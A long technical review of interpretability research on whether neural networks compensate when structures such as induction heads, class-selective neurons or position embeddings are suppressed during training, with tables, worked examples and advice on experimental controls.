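Both projects started from beliefs about single neurons that researchers have since revised. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons were never arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related ones. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

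Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An evaluator in 2022 who saw only the passages would probably have called this neuron uninterpretable. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

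The question is still open, because Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found some neurons with several unrelated jobs in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the MLP neurons of a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron's strong activations matter most, at least in this model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts measure how many neurons a prediction involves, not how many jobs each neuron has.

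If ordinary neurons mostly respond to one thing each, the 35% that evaluators found interpretable in 2022 reflects how quickly people could recognize what a neuron responds to more than how many things it responds to. We would still need to explain why the new activation function performs worse without LayerNorm, but the cause need not be the loss of superposition. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons, each representing something related to the fact. The new function would also shrink the combined contribution of those neurons, even if each had a clear meaning. LayerNorm may also simply have made training easier, which is why Elhage and colleagues first tried it.

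The work on class selectivity is less affected, because a neuron can respond to a single feature without being selective for a class. A neuron that detects grass, for example, responds to photographs of cows, golfers and picnics. Leavitt and Morcos showed that classifiers need few class-selective neurons. They also advised caution about relying on single neurons to explain how a network works, but they did not show that single neurons are meaningless.

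### Gone, or only out of sight

Class selectivity comes closest to having really disappeared, at least in the earlier layers that Leavitt and Morcos searched. The network must separate the classes by its final layer, but the task doesn't reward neurons in the middle layers for preferring a class, so training could remove that preference with little effect on performance. Near the output, where the task does reward selectivity, it survived in combinations of neurons, where a score computed for each neuron separately could not detect it.

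When Ranadive and colleagues began suppressing selectivity later in training, neurons in the first three modules became less selective and accuracy hardly changed. This result is harder to classify because they did not look for selectivity in combinations of neurons. The selectivity could have moved there or into the last module, which they left unpenalized. When they suppressed it from the start, accuracy suffered, so any such move did not make up for what the penalty disrupted.

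The spread-out signals in the SoLU models mostly seem to have survived suppression, much as copying survived the penalty on induction heads by using a neighboring position. The designers made this possible when they added LayerNorm to recover performance. It is still uncertain how much the models depend on these signals, because finding unrelated passages at low activations does not show that later layers use the signals. One could test this by zeroing the small activations just before LayerNorm, as Tigges and colleagues did with weak activations in an ordinary model. If the loss rose to about the level of the models without LayerNorm, the signals would account for most of the recovered performance.

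## How often networks compensate, and what decides it

Experiments that suppress a structure during training have had results ranging from full recovery to complete failure. The table compares the main ones. The last two rows come from Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), who left out the vectors that normally give a transformer the order of its tokens, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. Those rows show perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

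| What researchers suppressed, and how | Did it disappear? | What replaced it | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic attention in BERT, by a penalty | The recognizable pattern did | A strategy that is still mostly unknown | GLUE 0.73 instead of 0.74, BLiMP 0.62 instead of 0.75 |
| Induction attention, by a penalty | Only the usual pattern did | Attention to a neighboring position | Copying of random sequences survived |
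| Induction heads, by resetting their weights | No | About three times as many heads above a low threshold | Unknown |
| Seven of eight second-layer heads, by holding them at zero | Yes | The same mechanism in the remaining head | Slower learning |
| Neurons for place names in DistilBERT, by deletion | Yes | Probably other neurons, many in an earlier layer | F1 of 0.928 instead of 0.937 |
| Copying, by ignoring the loss on repeated pairs | Mostly | Perhaps nothing had to, for tasks that need more than copying | Copying down 66%, other tasks 19.5% instead of 20.6% |
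| Induction in a very small transformer, by ignoring the tokens that reward it | Almost entirely | Nothing known | Higher loss |
| Multiplication in attention heads, by uniform attention | Yes | Averaging, which ordinary networks may also use | None on modular addition |
| Class-selective neurons in ResNet18, by a penalty | Mostly, except near the output | Perhaps nothing had to | None detectable after a threefold reduction |
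| Signals spread over several neurons, by a new activation function | Only before normalization | Small activations that normalization enlarges | Equal to a model at most 5% smaller |
| Attention across two layers, by training one-layer models | Yes | Nothing | Little ability to use earlier text |
| Position embeddings in left-to-right models, by omission | Yes | Position information from the causal mask | Perplexity 13.10 instead of 13.05 |
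| Position embeddings in masked models, by omission | Yes | Nothing | Perplexity 147.18 instead of 4.06 |

Capabilities survived in most of these experiments, but that share doesn't measure how often networks compensate. Some of the capabilities probably never depended on the suppressed structure. Other experiments could be counted either way, such as the one with the suppressed BERT, whose results differed between GLUE and BLiMP. A stronger penalty or a longer run could also have changed the outcome.

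No published study seems to have sampled suppressions systematically, so nobody can say how often networks compensate. The published cases are a poor substitute for a systematic sample, because researchers mostly choose structures that are easy to recognize and that they already suspect matter, and they can change the method until it gives a clear result. Failed suppressions can also easily go unpublished, although Şahin and colleagues did describe the penalties that failed before they tried HAPAX.

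An experiment's outcome may also affect whether researchers publish it. Suppose networks compensate in 50 of 100 experiments, and researchers publish 30 of those 50 but only 15 of the 50 in which the capability disappears. Two thirds of the published experiments would then show compensation, although the true rate is one half. The bias could also run the other way, and it is hard to guess which is more likely. Researchers may prefer to publish cases where the capability survives because they are surprising, or cases where it disappears because they support the simpler claim that the structure was necessary.

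Singh and colleagues come closest to measuring how often networks compensate. All eight of their single-head networks learned the task, but the runs had the same task, mechanism and starting weights, so they are closer to one independent case than to eight.

A larger grid of experiments could help researchers measure how often networks compensate. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) covered 57 combinations of task and attention mask, three model sizes and ten variants of attention, including uniform attention and attention without position information, to test theories of what transformers can compute. To measure compensation this way, researchers would also have to check whether the ordinary networks used what each variant removes.

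### Parts change without any suppression

Even in ordinary training, the parts of a network that first perform a function may not be the ones performing it at the end. A researcher who doesn't know how much these parts normally change could mistake the change for a response to suppression.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of three language models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. At up to ten checkpoints per model, Xu counted every head whose attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a uniform baseline. The overlap between the first set of such heads and the final set was

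overlap = (heads in both sets) / (heads in either set)

The overlap between the early and final sets of induction heads was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. OLMo gained heads without losing any and ended with three, so an overlap of 0.33 means it started with one. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also faded. OLMoE's top two fell from 165 to 3 times the baseline and from 156 to 1 times the baseline.

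Xu then ablated the fading heads to see whether they still contributed. In Pythia, removing them lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but made no measurable difference at the end of training. By then they attended mostly to the first token of the text. OLMoE's two strongest fading heads had instead become duplicate-token heads, which find the earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A head can therefore still help with induction after it stops looking like an induction head, so the low overlap makes the working mechanism seem to have changed more than it did.

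Xu concludes that the capability stays stable while the heads change, but the test results don't fully support this. Final accuracy was only about 4% to 5%, but it must have been above 10% when the circuit formed, because removing heads lowered it by 10.2 points. Some heads may therefore have faded because the models became worse at this task. Each model also had only one training run.

Grammar is a cleaner example because performance stayed high. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B. The models had to give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet" and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet", and got credit only if they were right on both. Median accuracy across the ten seeds was 96.9% after 2,000 training steps and 91.7%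 after the full 143,000.

Yao and colleagues ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to carrying the subject's number to the verb. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of this information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The neurons that register the subject's number were much more stable. Twenty-one neurons together accounted for at least half of the effect at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. Many of the same neurons came to send their information through the new head.

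In a suppressed network, this would look just like relocation. If someone had penalized the layer-15 heads from step 2,000 onward and later found the layer-13 head active, the penalty would seem to have caused a change that happens without it. Comparing the network with an unsuppressed run at the same checkpoints would prevent this mistake, and using several seeds would be better.

Some of the apparent turnover comes from the method of measurement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two methods of finding the components responsible for a task. The two methods' results for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's results for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Xu and Yao and colleagues each used one method throughout, so this problem affects their comparisons less, but figures from studies that use different methods can't be compared directly.

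### Whether training still rewards the function

Copying survived when Şahin and colleagues penalized the induction pattern, because predicting repeated text still lowered the loss. But it fell by two thirds when they excluded that text from the loss. Class selectivity in image classifiers also survived mainly where the task rewards it, near the output.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) varied the reward for induction by training small Pythia models on ordinary text mixed with different shares of repeated-token passages, which an induction head can predict. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction formed in none of the 12 runs where these passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but it formed in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, it did not form even with eight times as many tokens in each training step. Larger models had a lower threshold, about 17% at 410 million parameters.

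Whether a network compensates seems to depend on how much the function contributes to learning compared with everything else the network has to learn. In a small artificial task, Dong diluted the useful examples with random tokens, and learning took no longer even when the examples were eight times rarer. Random tokens can't be predicted, so they don't push the weights in any consistent direction. When Dong instead diluted the examples with 24 other copying skills, more than the network had heads for, learning slowed sharply and a threshold appeared.

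Keeping a structure takes much less reward than building one. In the same artificial task, all eight trained networks kept their circuit when the useful examples fell to 2% of the data, but only two kept it at 0.1%, and none at zero. This may be why the near-repetitions that HAPAX missed were enough for a little copying to survive.

The percentages apply only to this setup. Dong's runs used far fewer tokens per step than the original Pythia training, in which ordinary text was enough to produce induction heads.

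### Whether the information has another path

Even a strong reward can't preserve a capability if the network has no other way to get the information it needs. The word-order experiments are an especially clear example, because the same omission did almost no harm to one kind of model but ruined another.

Attention by itself ignores token order, because the contents a head compares don't depend on position. Most transformers therefore receive explicit position information. Haviv and colleagues compared models without it to models that used one of three common methods: a learned vector for each position, fixed vectors built from sine waves, or ALiBi, which lowers a head's attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. The table gives perplexities on text not used in training.

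| Position information | WikiText-103, left to right | The Pile, left to right | The Pile, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine-wave vectors | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The left-to-right models had 247 million parameters on WikiText-103 and 1.3 billion on the Pile. Those without position information always did slightly worse than those with it. On WikiText-103, their perplexity was 0.55 worse than with learned position vectors, while changing only the seed of a similar model can shift perplexity by up to 0.9. The result also held for other tasks. Haviv and colleagues cite an experiment by Scao and others in which a model without position information averaged 41.23% on 27 tasks, compared with 41.72% for learned vectors and 43.70% for ALiBi.

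The masked model, which is the same kind of model as BERT, failed to learn the task. Its perplexity was 147, meaning that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.7%, compared with about 25% for the models that had position information.

Haviv and colleagues attribute the difference to the causal mask, the rule that a left-to-right model can attend only to the current and earlier tokens. Suppose the first token contributes a value of 1 to a head's output and every other token contributes 0. If the head spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see, its output at position i is

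1/i

The output is 1/2 at position 2 and 1/10 at position 10, so later layers can work out the position from it. In a masked model, every position attends to all n tokens, so the output is 1/n everywhere. Haviv and colleagues only conjectured that models count this way, but Kazemnejad and others later proved that the first attention layer of a left-to-right model can recover every position exactly.

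To test whether trained models do this, Haviv and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict each token's position from the vectors at each layer. In the model without position information, the predictions were no better than chance at the first layer. They became informative within four layers, and by the middle of the network they were about as accurate as in the model with learned vectors. They were less precise later in the text, as expected if the model counts tokens, because the value 1/i falls by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only about 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

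The ALiBi model has the same mask and also lacks position vectors, but its layers seemed to contain less information about absolute position. This suggests that the information is not an automatic effect of the mask. Apparently, training builds it up to compensate when a model has no other source of it.

The model also uses word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens preceding the one to be predicted, the loss rose from about 4 to about 11, roughly what a model would get by giving all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. A model that had lost only the order could still have achieved a lower loss by favoring common words, so shuffling probably disrupted the model in other ways too. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the model's performance depends on word order.

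Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) notes that it applies only to left-to-right models, not to the bidirectional ones used for translation or transcription. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model without positional embeddings to a stronger baseline, a model with rotary embeddings. These are used in most current models and rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The model without positional embeddings had a visibly higher loss throughout training on 16 billion tokens.

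The path through the mask also gets worse with length. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simple case in which attention is even. Around position 1,000, two outputs ten positions apart have 99% of their averaged tokens in common, so they are almost identical. If a layer can attend only to the last 64 tokens, the overlap is 84% wherever the two positions are, and nearby tokens remain easier to tell from distant ones. Recent models, including the 2026 large language model Kimi K3, use this effect by alternating layers that attend to the whole text and have no position information with layers that mix mostly nearby tokens. But the local layers often have their own position embeddings, so the success of these models doesn't show that the mask alone is enough.

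The effect of forcing attention to be uniform also depends on the task. It did no harm in modular addition, because averaging two numbers' vectors preserves most of what the network needs. But averaging works poorly for retrieving one particular item from a long text. Altabaa and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer limited to uniform attention must be exponentially large to solve a retrieval task that ordinary attention solves efficiently, and they found the same gap in trained networks.

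### Spare capacity

To replace a suppressed structure, a network also needs spare components. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup attention heads in GPT-2, but Singh and colleagues' network had spare heads even without dropout.

Larger models seem to have more spare capacity. Dong ablated heads one at a time to see which ones copying depends on. In the smallest model, soon after the ability formed, copying depended on exactly two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head. In models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, accuracy at the end of training stayed at 0.95 whichever head was removed. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found something similar for heads that help tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Ablating these heads did more harm in Pythia-14M than in Pythia-410M.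 Both results come from ablation, so they don't show that large models would have learned equally well without these heads.

We can learn even less about training from the number of circuits that can explain a finished model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a network contains many sets of connections that overlap little and still reproduce the same behavior. But the proof relies on there being so many possible sets that some will add up to nearly the same output by coincidence. Those sets need not be separate routes that training could strengthen.

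Direct evidence about the effect of size requires training networks of different sizes. When Haviv and colleagues did this, the gap between models given no position information and models using ALiBi shrank from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion. In one of Dong's artificial tasks, where the network had to add two earlier tokens, reducing its width from 256 to 64 increased the time it took to learn from 300 steps to 2,000.

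Free components help less if several have to change together before any of them is useful. Dong tested this with a task whose answer depended on K earlier bits, where knowing fewer than K of them gave no information about the answer. Networks that lacked three of the necessary parts took about 4,600 steps to learn the task when K was 3, 6,200 when K was 4, and 5,400 when K was 5. The parts a network already had made no clear difference, although the uncertainty in these times is large. Each further missing part made learning much slower, by a factor of more than 11 in one comparison.

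Real circuits are usually easier to rebuild, because many of their parts are useful on their own and training creates them anyway. For the Pythia models, Dong estimates that each additional part lengthens the wait for a circuit by only about a quarter. This fits how readily induction heads formed again after Şahin and colleagues reset them, which left only one part missing.

### When suppression starts and ends

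Suppression that starts late tends to do less harm. In the image classifiers that Ranadive and colleagues studied, a penalty on class selectivity lowered accuracy if it applied from the beginning but not if it started after one epoch. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with rotary position embeddings for 14,000 steps, removed the embeddings, and trained it for 2,000 more. It matched the loss of a model that kept its embeddings for all 16,000 steps and did better than one that never had any.

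The proposed explanation is that position embeddings help attention heads specialize. At the start of training, the vectors for different tokens are nearly alike, so a head without position information attends almost evenly to all of them. The gradients that would teach it to favor the current or previous token are therefore small. If a text repeats a single token, the head's query and key gradients are exactly zero. With rotary embeddings, heads can specialize quickly, and the model then needs only a short period of further training to work without the embeddings.

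Ending suppression late may do more harm. Dong tested this by training Pythia-70M on plain text for a chosen number of steps, then switching to a mix that was about half repeated passages. Plain text alone never produced induction in this setup, so the model went without that capability before the switch.

| Steps on plain text first | Further steps until induction formed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 ± 44 |
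| 600 | 1,108 ± 66 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 ± 65 |
| 3,600 | Not within 4,400 steps |

Dong describes this as a delay that grows until the capability can never form. With five seeds per condition, the difference between no wait and a long one is convincing, but the shape of the curve is not, because the delay doubled after the first 600 steps and then stayed the same for the next 600. Dong had predicted that the delay would level off, and reports the result at 3,600 steps as a failed prediction.

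The finding that induction never forms also holds only for a fixed mix of data. When Dong raised the share of repeated passages, induction formed in neither run between 60% and 69%, in two of three runs at 71%, and in both runs at 72% or more. Giving the query and key weights new random values also restored learning, in all six runs. Learning did not return in any run when the value and output weights were randomized instead, or when the network was left alone. The obstacle was therefore where the model's heads attended, not a general loss of the ability to learn.

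Dong attributes the delay to heads settling into patterns that help with plain text, until too few are free to learn induction. Attention did become more concentrated during the wait, and the increase correlated closely with the delay, though across only a handful of waiting times. But giving the weights new random values also undoes any growth in their size, and large weights can make attention slow to change whether or not a head is doing anything useful. Shrinking the query and key weights without randomizing them would help separate the two explanations.

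Large models probably do not face a comparable deadline. Dong put the deadline at about 3,200 steps for a model with 70 million parameters, but found none within 6,000 steps at 160 million parameters or 8,000 steps at 410 million. In OLMo-1B, waiting lengthened the delay from about 247 steps to 471 in one run and 799 in another, but induction still formed in both.

The turnover in ordinary models also counts against a strict version of the idea. One of OLMo's three final induction heads showed no sign of induction early on and passed Xu's threshold only at the last checkpoint, after 3 trillion tokens. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B moved to a new head long after the model had mastered the task. Heads can evidently take on new functions late in training, at least when the capability already exists and the training data have favored it throughout. When Chen and colleagues lifted their penalty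 late, BERT's syntactic attention met neither condition and no longer emerged suddenly, which is what Dong's account would predict.

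## What to conclude when a capability survives or disappears

Suppose researchers suppress a structure, train the network, and then test a capability they thought depended on it. Whether the capability survives or disappears, the result has several possible explanations. The table lists a finding that would support each one.

| Result | Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
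| Survives | Incomplete suppression | Ablating what is left of the structure removes the capability |
| Survives | Another skill can pass the test | The network does as well on a version that doesn't need the capability |
| Survives | Independence | Ablating the whole structure in an ordinary network does little harm |
| Survives | Relocation | Ablating the suspected replacement removes the capability, and the network makes the same kinds of mistakes as an ordinary one |
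| Survives | Alternative mechanism | Ablating the suspected replacement removes the capability, and the network fails on different inputs |
| Disappears | Training stopped too soon | The capability appears after longer training, with the suppression still in place |
| Disappears | Damage to something else | An equally costly penalty on something unrelated does as much harm |
| Disappears | An early substitute blocks the usual structure | The capability stays away after researchers lift the suppression, but returns once they remove the substitute |
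| Disappears | Missing training signal | The capability returns when training rewards it again, with the structure still suppressed |
| Disappears | Necessity | Only bringing back the structure restores the capability |

Few of these findings are decisive alone, and more than one explanation can be true at once.

### When a capability survives

A structural score can mislead researchers about whether the suppression worked. The penalty on induction attention showed that a function can still work when its score is low. A score above zero also doesn't necessarily mean that training built anything. Şahin and colleagues found that untrained heads can already lean slightly toward induction. Two heads that did were among the three with the highest final prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, which had the same starting weights. Some of the structure that seemed to survive suppression may have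 come from those random starting weights.

An untrained network with the same seed is a better baseline for the heads' scores than zero. Ablating the high-scoring heads then shows whether the capability uses them. Another test is to train several networks with different strengths of suppression. If the capability depends on what is left of the structure, accuracy should fall as less remains.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. HAPAX training discourages copying, yet the model got better early in training at completing repeated Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy on these never rose above what it achieved early on for passages that appeared only once, so it was probably using its general knowledge of language. Running the test without the repetition revealed this, much as keeping the right answer out of the examples revealed label copying.

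To test whether a capability is independent of a structure, researchers can ablate the whole structure at once in an ordinary network. If they remove only one head, the remaining heads may compensate for it. But later components may have adapted to the structure, so ablating it can impair the capability even if the capability never needed it. Chen and colleagues borrow the term "spandrel" from evolutionary biology for a trait that seems essential but arose as a side effect, as the human chin may have.

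If the network did compensate, inputs on which two mechanisms would produce different outputs can help identify the new one. For example, the sequence "sea red red" can test the copying model that seems to read each word from the position next to the usual one. An ordinary induction head at the second "red" can match its own position, which holds a "red" that follows a "red", and so predict a third. The neighboring-position route would have to read from the position after that, which doesn't exist yet. A network that copies longer sequences well but doesn't predict the third "red" is probably using the neighboring position. The test also needs an ordinary network for comparison, because models may have other ways to predict that a word will repeat.

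### A worked example

Ablating the suspected replacement is the most direct test for compensation, but the result means little without the same ablation in a normally trained network. For example, researchers could train one model normally and another with its usual heads for a task suppressed, then ablate the head suspected of replacing them in both models.

| | Accuracy before ablation | Accuracy after ablation | Cost of ablation |
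|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Suppressed model | 85% | 40% | 45 points |

The head's importance grew by

(85 − 40) − (90 − 88) = 43 points

Gong and colleagues make the same kind of comparison within one trained network in conditional co-ablation, whereas the comparison here is between two networks trained differently.

The suppressed model depends on this head far more than the ordinary model does, which is evidence against independence. If the suppression had left the capability's mechanism alone, ablating the head should have lowered performance by about the same amount in both models. The 45-point drop alone would not be evidence against independence, because the task might always need this head.

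But the head itself may not have changed. It could do the same job in the ordinary model, where the usual heads cover for it when it is missing. To find out, the researchers can ablate the usual heads in the ordinary model, and then the candidate as well. Here are two invented outcomes:

| Ordinary model | Usual heads ablated | Candidate also ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 87% | 42% |
| Outcome B | 50% | 48% |

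Only outcome B is clear evidence of compensation. In that outcome, the candidate contributes little even when the usual heads are gone, which suggests that it learned the job because of the suppression. In outcome A, the candidate could already do the job, so suppression mainly revealed a backup that forms anyway.

Accuracy can also exaggerate the change. It measures only whether the right answer has the highest logit, so a model with a large margin can lose some of it without making more mistakes. Suppose the head adds 2 to the margin in both models, and the average margin is 5 in the ordinary model and 1.5 in the suppressed one. Removing the head lowers the averages to 3 and −0.5, so the ordinary model still gets most answers right while the suppressed one gets most wrong, even though the head contributed the same amount to each. The researchers should compare margins as well as accuracies.

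Chance is another possible explanation. Two ordinary models trained with different seeds may use different heads for the same job, so ablating the same head could easily lower one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 45. Starting both models from the same weights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the researchers need several pairs of models. They also need to choose the candidate head before looking at the final test. If they ablate 128 heads and report the one whose effect grew most, chance will inflate the reported growth.

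The table also doesn't show what the head does. It might copy the answer, or supply information that many other components need. If ablating it also ruins the prediction of ordinary text, we learn little about this task in particular from the 45-point drop. The remaining 40% accuracy also needs to be compared with guessing. If there are four equally likely answers, guessing gives 25%, so some other part of the network would still be contributing. If there are two, guessing gives 50%, and 40% would be worse than that.

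The ablation can't distinguish relocation from an alternative mechanism, because removing the head would do similar damage in both cases. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to trace what the head reads and writes, or find inputs for which the two mechanisms would produce different outputs.

### When training stops too soon

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, suppressed directions of learning instead of heads or neurons. Each training step changes many weights at once, and Honarvar broke these changes down into fixed patterns called modes:

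change at step t = Σ aₖ(t) uₖ

Here uₖ is a direction in which many weights move together in fixed proportions, and aₖ(t) is how far they move along it at step t. The leading modes are those whose movement changed the network's output most.

The network was a transformer with one layer and 13,472 weights. It read a marker for the task followed by five tokens, such as "C A B D A", and had to answer "B", the token that had followed the first "A". There were 1,080 such sequences, and Honarvar trained on 864 and tested on the other 216. After a full training run, Honarvar restarted from the same initial weights and removed the leading modes from every gradient g:

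new g = g − Σ (uₖ · g) uₖ

Removing the leading modes keeps the weights from ever moving along those directions. One kind of control removed other modes, chosen because the weights had moved about as far along them as along the leading modes, but with less effect on the output. Another removed scrambled copies of the leading modes, which kept their size within each group of weights but changed which weights moved together. The table gives average test accuracy over five seeds. Where it gives a range, the range covers the averages for removing one, three and five directions.

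| Directions removed | Step 7,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Leading mode | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Three leading modes | 21.5% | 35.6% |
| Five leading modes | 38.6% | 48.3% |
| Modes with similar movement | 86.1–89.1% | 93.2–98.0% |
| Scrambled leading modes | 95.7–96.0% | 99.5% |

Removing even one leading mode badly slowed learning. By the end of training, the networks missing one or three modes scored about 33%, which is what a network would score by picking at random among the three other tokens in the sequence. But Honarvar notes that training stopped at step 10,000, so the runs can't show whether the networks would eventually have recovered. On average, accuracy was still rising in all three conditions.

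The results suggest that a better solution was available to the networks missing only the first mode. They averaged 34.6%, while the networks missing that mode and four others averaged 48.3%. Any weights possible with all five modes removed are also possible with only the first removed. So in at least one seed, the network missing one mode could have had better weights that training had not found, and slow learning must explain at least part of the loss.

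The scrambled modes are a weak control. A random direction in 13,472 dimensions contains almost none of the gradient, so removing it hardly restricts the network. Removing modes with similar movement is a fairer comparison, because the weights had moved along them. In that comparison, 13 of 15 runs still reached 90% accuracy, so the leading modes mattered for reasons beyond how much movement they carried. But Honarvar did not connect them to particular components or circuits. The experiment also doesn't test whether ordinary induction heads are necessary, since a one-layer transformer can't form them.

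No fixed amount of extra training can prove that a capability will never appear. Researchers can learn more by finding which step delays it. Singh and colleagues gave their small transformer the output of a fully trained first layer from the start of training, and the sudden drop in loss came after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. They also studied matching and copying separately, supplying the rest of the computation each time. The network took longer to learn matching when there were more image classes, and longer to learn copying when there were more labels, but neither change slowed the other skill.

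The same approach could work in a suppressed network. If supplying one missing step brings the capability back, the network was able to learn the rest, and the problem was that step. If only restoring the suppressed structure helps, there is a stronger case that the capability depends on it.

### When suppression damages something else

A penalty can harm a capability even if the capability doesn't depend on the structure. The usual safeguard is a matched control intervention, but researchers have to decide what to match. The random-masking control for HAPAX left out the same number of tokens as HAPAX, but after 5,000 steps its validation loss was 2.70, compared with 3.76 for HAPAX and 2.67 for the ordinary model.

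Comparing the models at matched loss instead would also have been misleading, because HAPAX is meant to make repeated text harder to predict. A better check for general damage is the loss on text whose prediction should not depend on the suppressed structure. Şahin and colleagues measured this loss at positions 50 and 500, on tokens that exact copying could not predict. HAPAX had a lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions, so there is no sign that it damaged prediction in general.

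A control for an attention penalty could match both the size of the penalty and how much it slows early learning. Several different controls are better than one, since any single control may affect something important or something the network hardly uses.

Geneticists have a similar problem. They can disable a zebrafish gene with a permanent mutation or knock it down with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks the gene's messenger RNA. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes a 2015 experiment by Rossi and others on *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Knocking it down caused severe vascular defects, but most mutants had no obvious defects. The mutants, unlike the fish given the morpholino, made more of certain related proteins, which may have compensated for the disabled gene.

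When Rossi and others injected the morpholino into the mutants, it did little or no harm. This favors compensation in this case over side effects of the morpholino, which is how other researchers explain such differences. But in *Innate Immune Response and Off-Target Mis-splicing Are Common Morpholino-Induced Side Effects*, Gentsch, Spruce and colleagues (2018) did find side effects in frogs, where morpholinos provoked immune responses and disrupted the RNA of other genes.

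Compensation also depends on the kind of mutation. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* that the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, not the missing protein, triggers compensation. Deleting the whole gene produces no such RNA, and the defects are more severe.

*Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) recommends injecting mutants with the morpholino as a general test. The mutants already lack the gene's function, so any added harm must be a side effect.

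Researchers could test a penalty in the same way, by applying it to a network that can't form the structure. For example, they could penalize the induction pattern in a one-layer transformer. If the penalty made the network worse, the cause would have to be something other than the loss of ordinary induction heads. The test can miss side effects that arise only in deeper networks, so finding no harm would be less informative than finding harm.

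### When a substitute or a missing reward is to blame

Lifting the suppression penalty shows whether the network can still develop the usual structure. If the capability returns without the structure, the capability didn't need it, and the penalty was probably doing some other harm. If both return, but the structure returns first, the capability may depend on it. However, lifting the penalty also removes its side effects, so the two could recover for unrelated reasons.

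If neither the structure nor the capability returns after the penalty is removed, a substitute learned during suppression may be preventing it. This is one possible explanation for why syntactic attention no longer emerged suddenly in BERT after long suppression. Researchers could test it by identifying the components that carry the substitute, resetting them to new random weights and continuing to train without the penalty. As a control, they would need to reset the same number of other components in a second copy of the network. New random weights can make a network easier to train for many reasons, so a recovery in both copies would not show that the substitute was responsible.

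HAPAX can't show whether copying needs induction heads, because it stopped rewarding copying by any route. To find out, researchers would have to reward copying while using some other method to keep the heads from forming. Ideally they would train four networks, one for each combination of reward and suppression. If copying developed in both networks that had the reward and in neither of the others, it would depend on the reward and not on the heads. If it developed only in the network that had both the reward and the heads, the heads would be necessary, or at least very hard to replace.

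The reward must also be large enough for the network to learn a new route. Adding more training examples that require the capability would test this, but if the network then compensated, that would show only that it can do so under stronger training pressure than usual.

### What several seeds can show

One network that develops a capability without a structure is enough to refute the claim that the structure is strictly necessary. No number of failures proves the claim, but more failures make it more plausible. If a network would compensate in a share p of independent training runs, the chance that none of n runs compensates is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

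p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without compensation | Networks might still compensate in up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% of runs |
| 5 | 45% of runs |
| 20 | 14% of runs |

Three seeds, a common number in these experiments, are too few to rule out that most networks would compensate. They can still be enough to show that suppression usually does harm, if the harm is large compared with the variation between runs.

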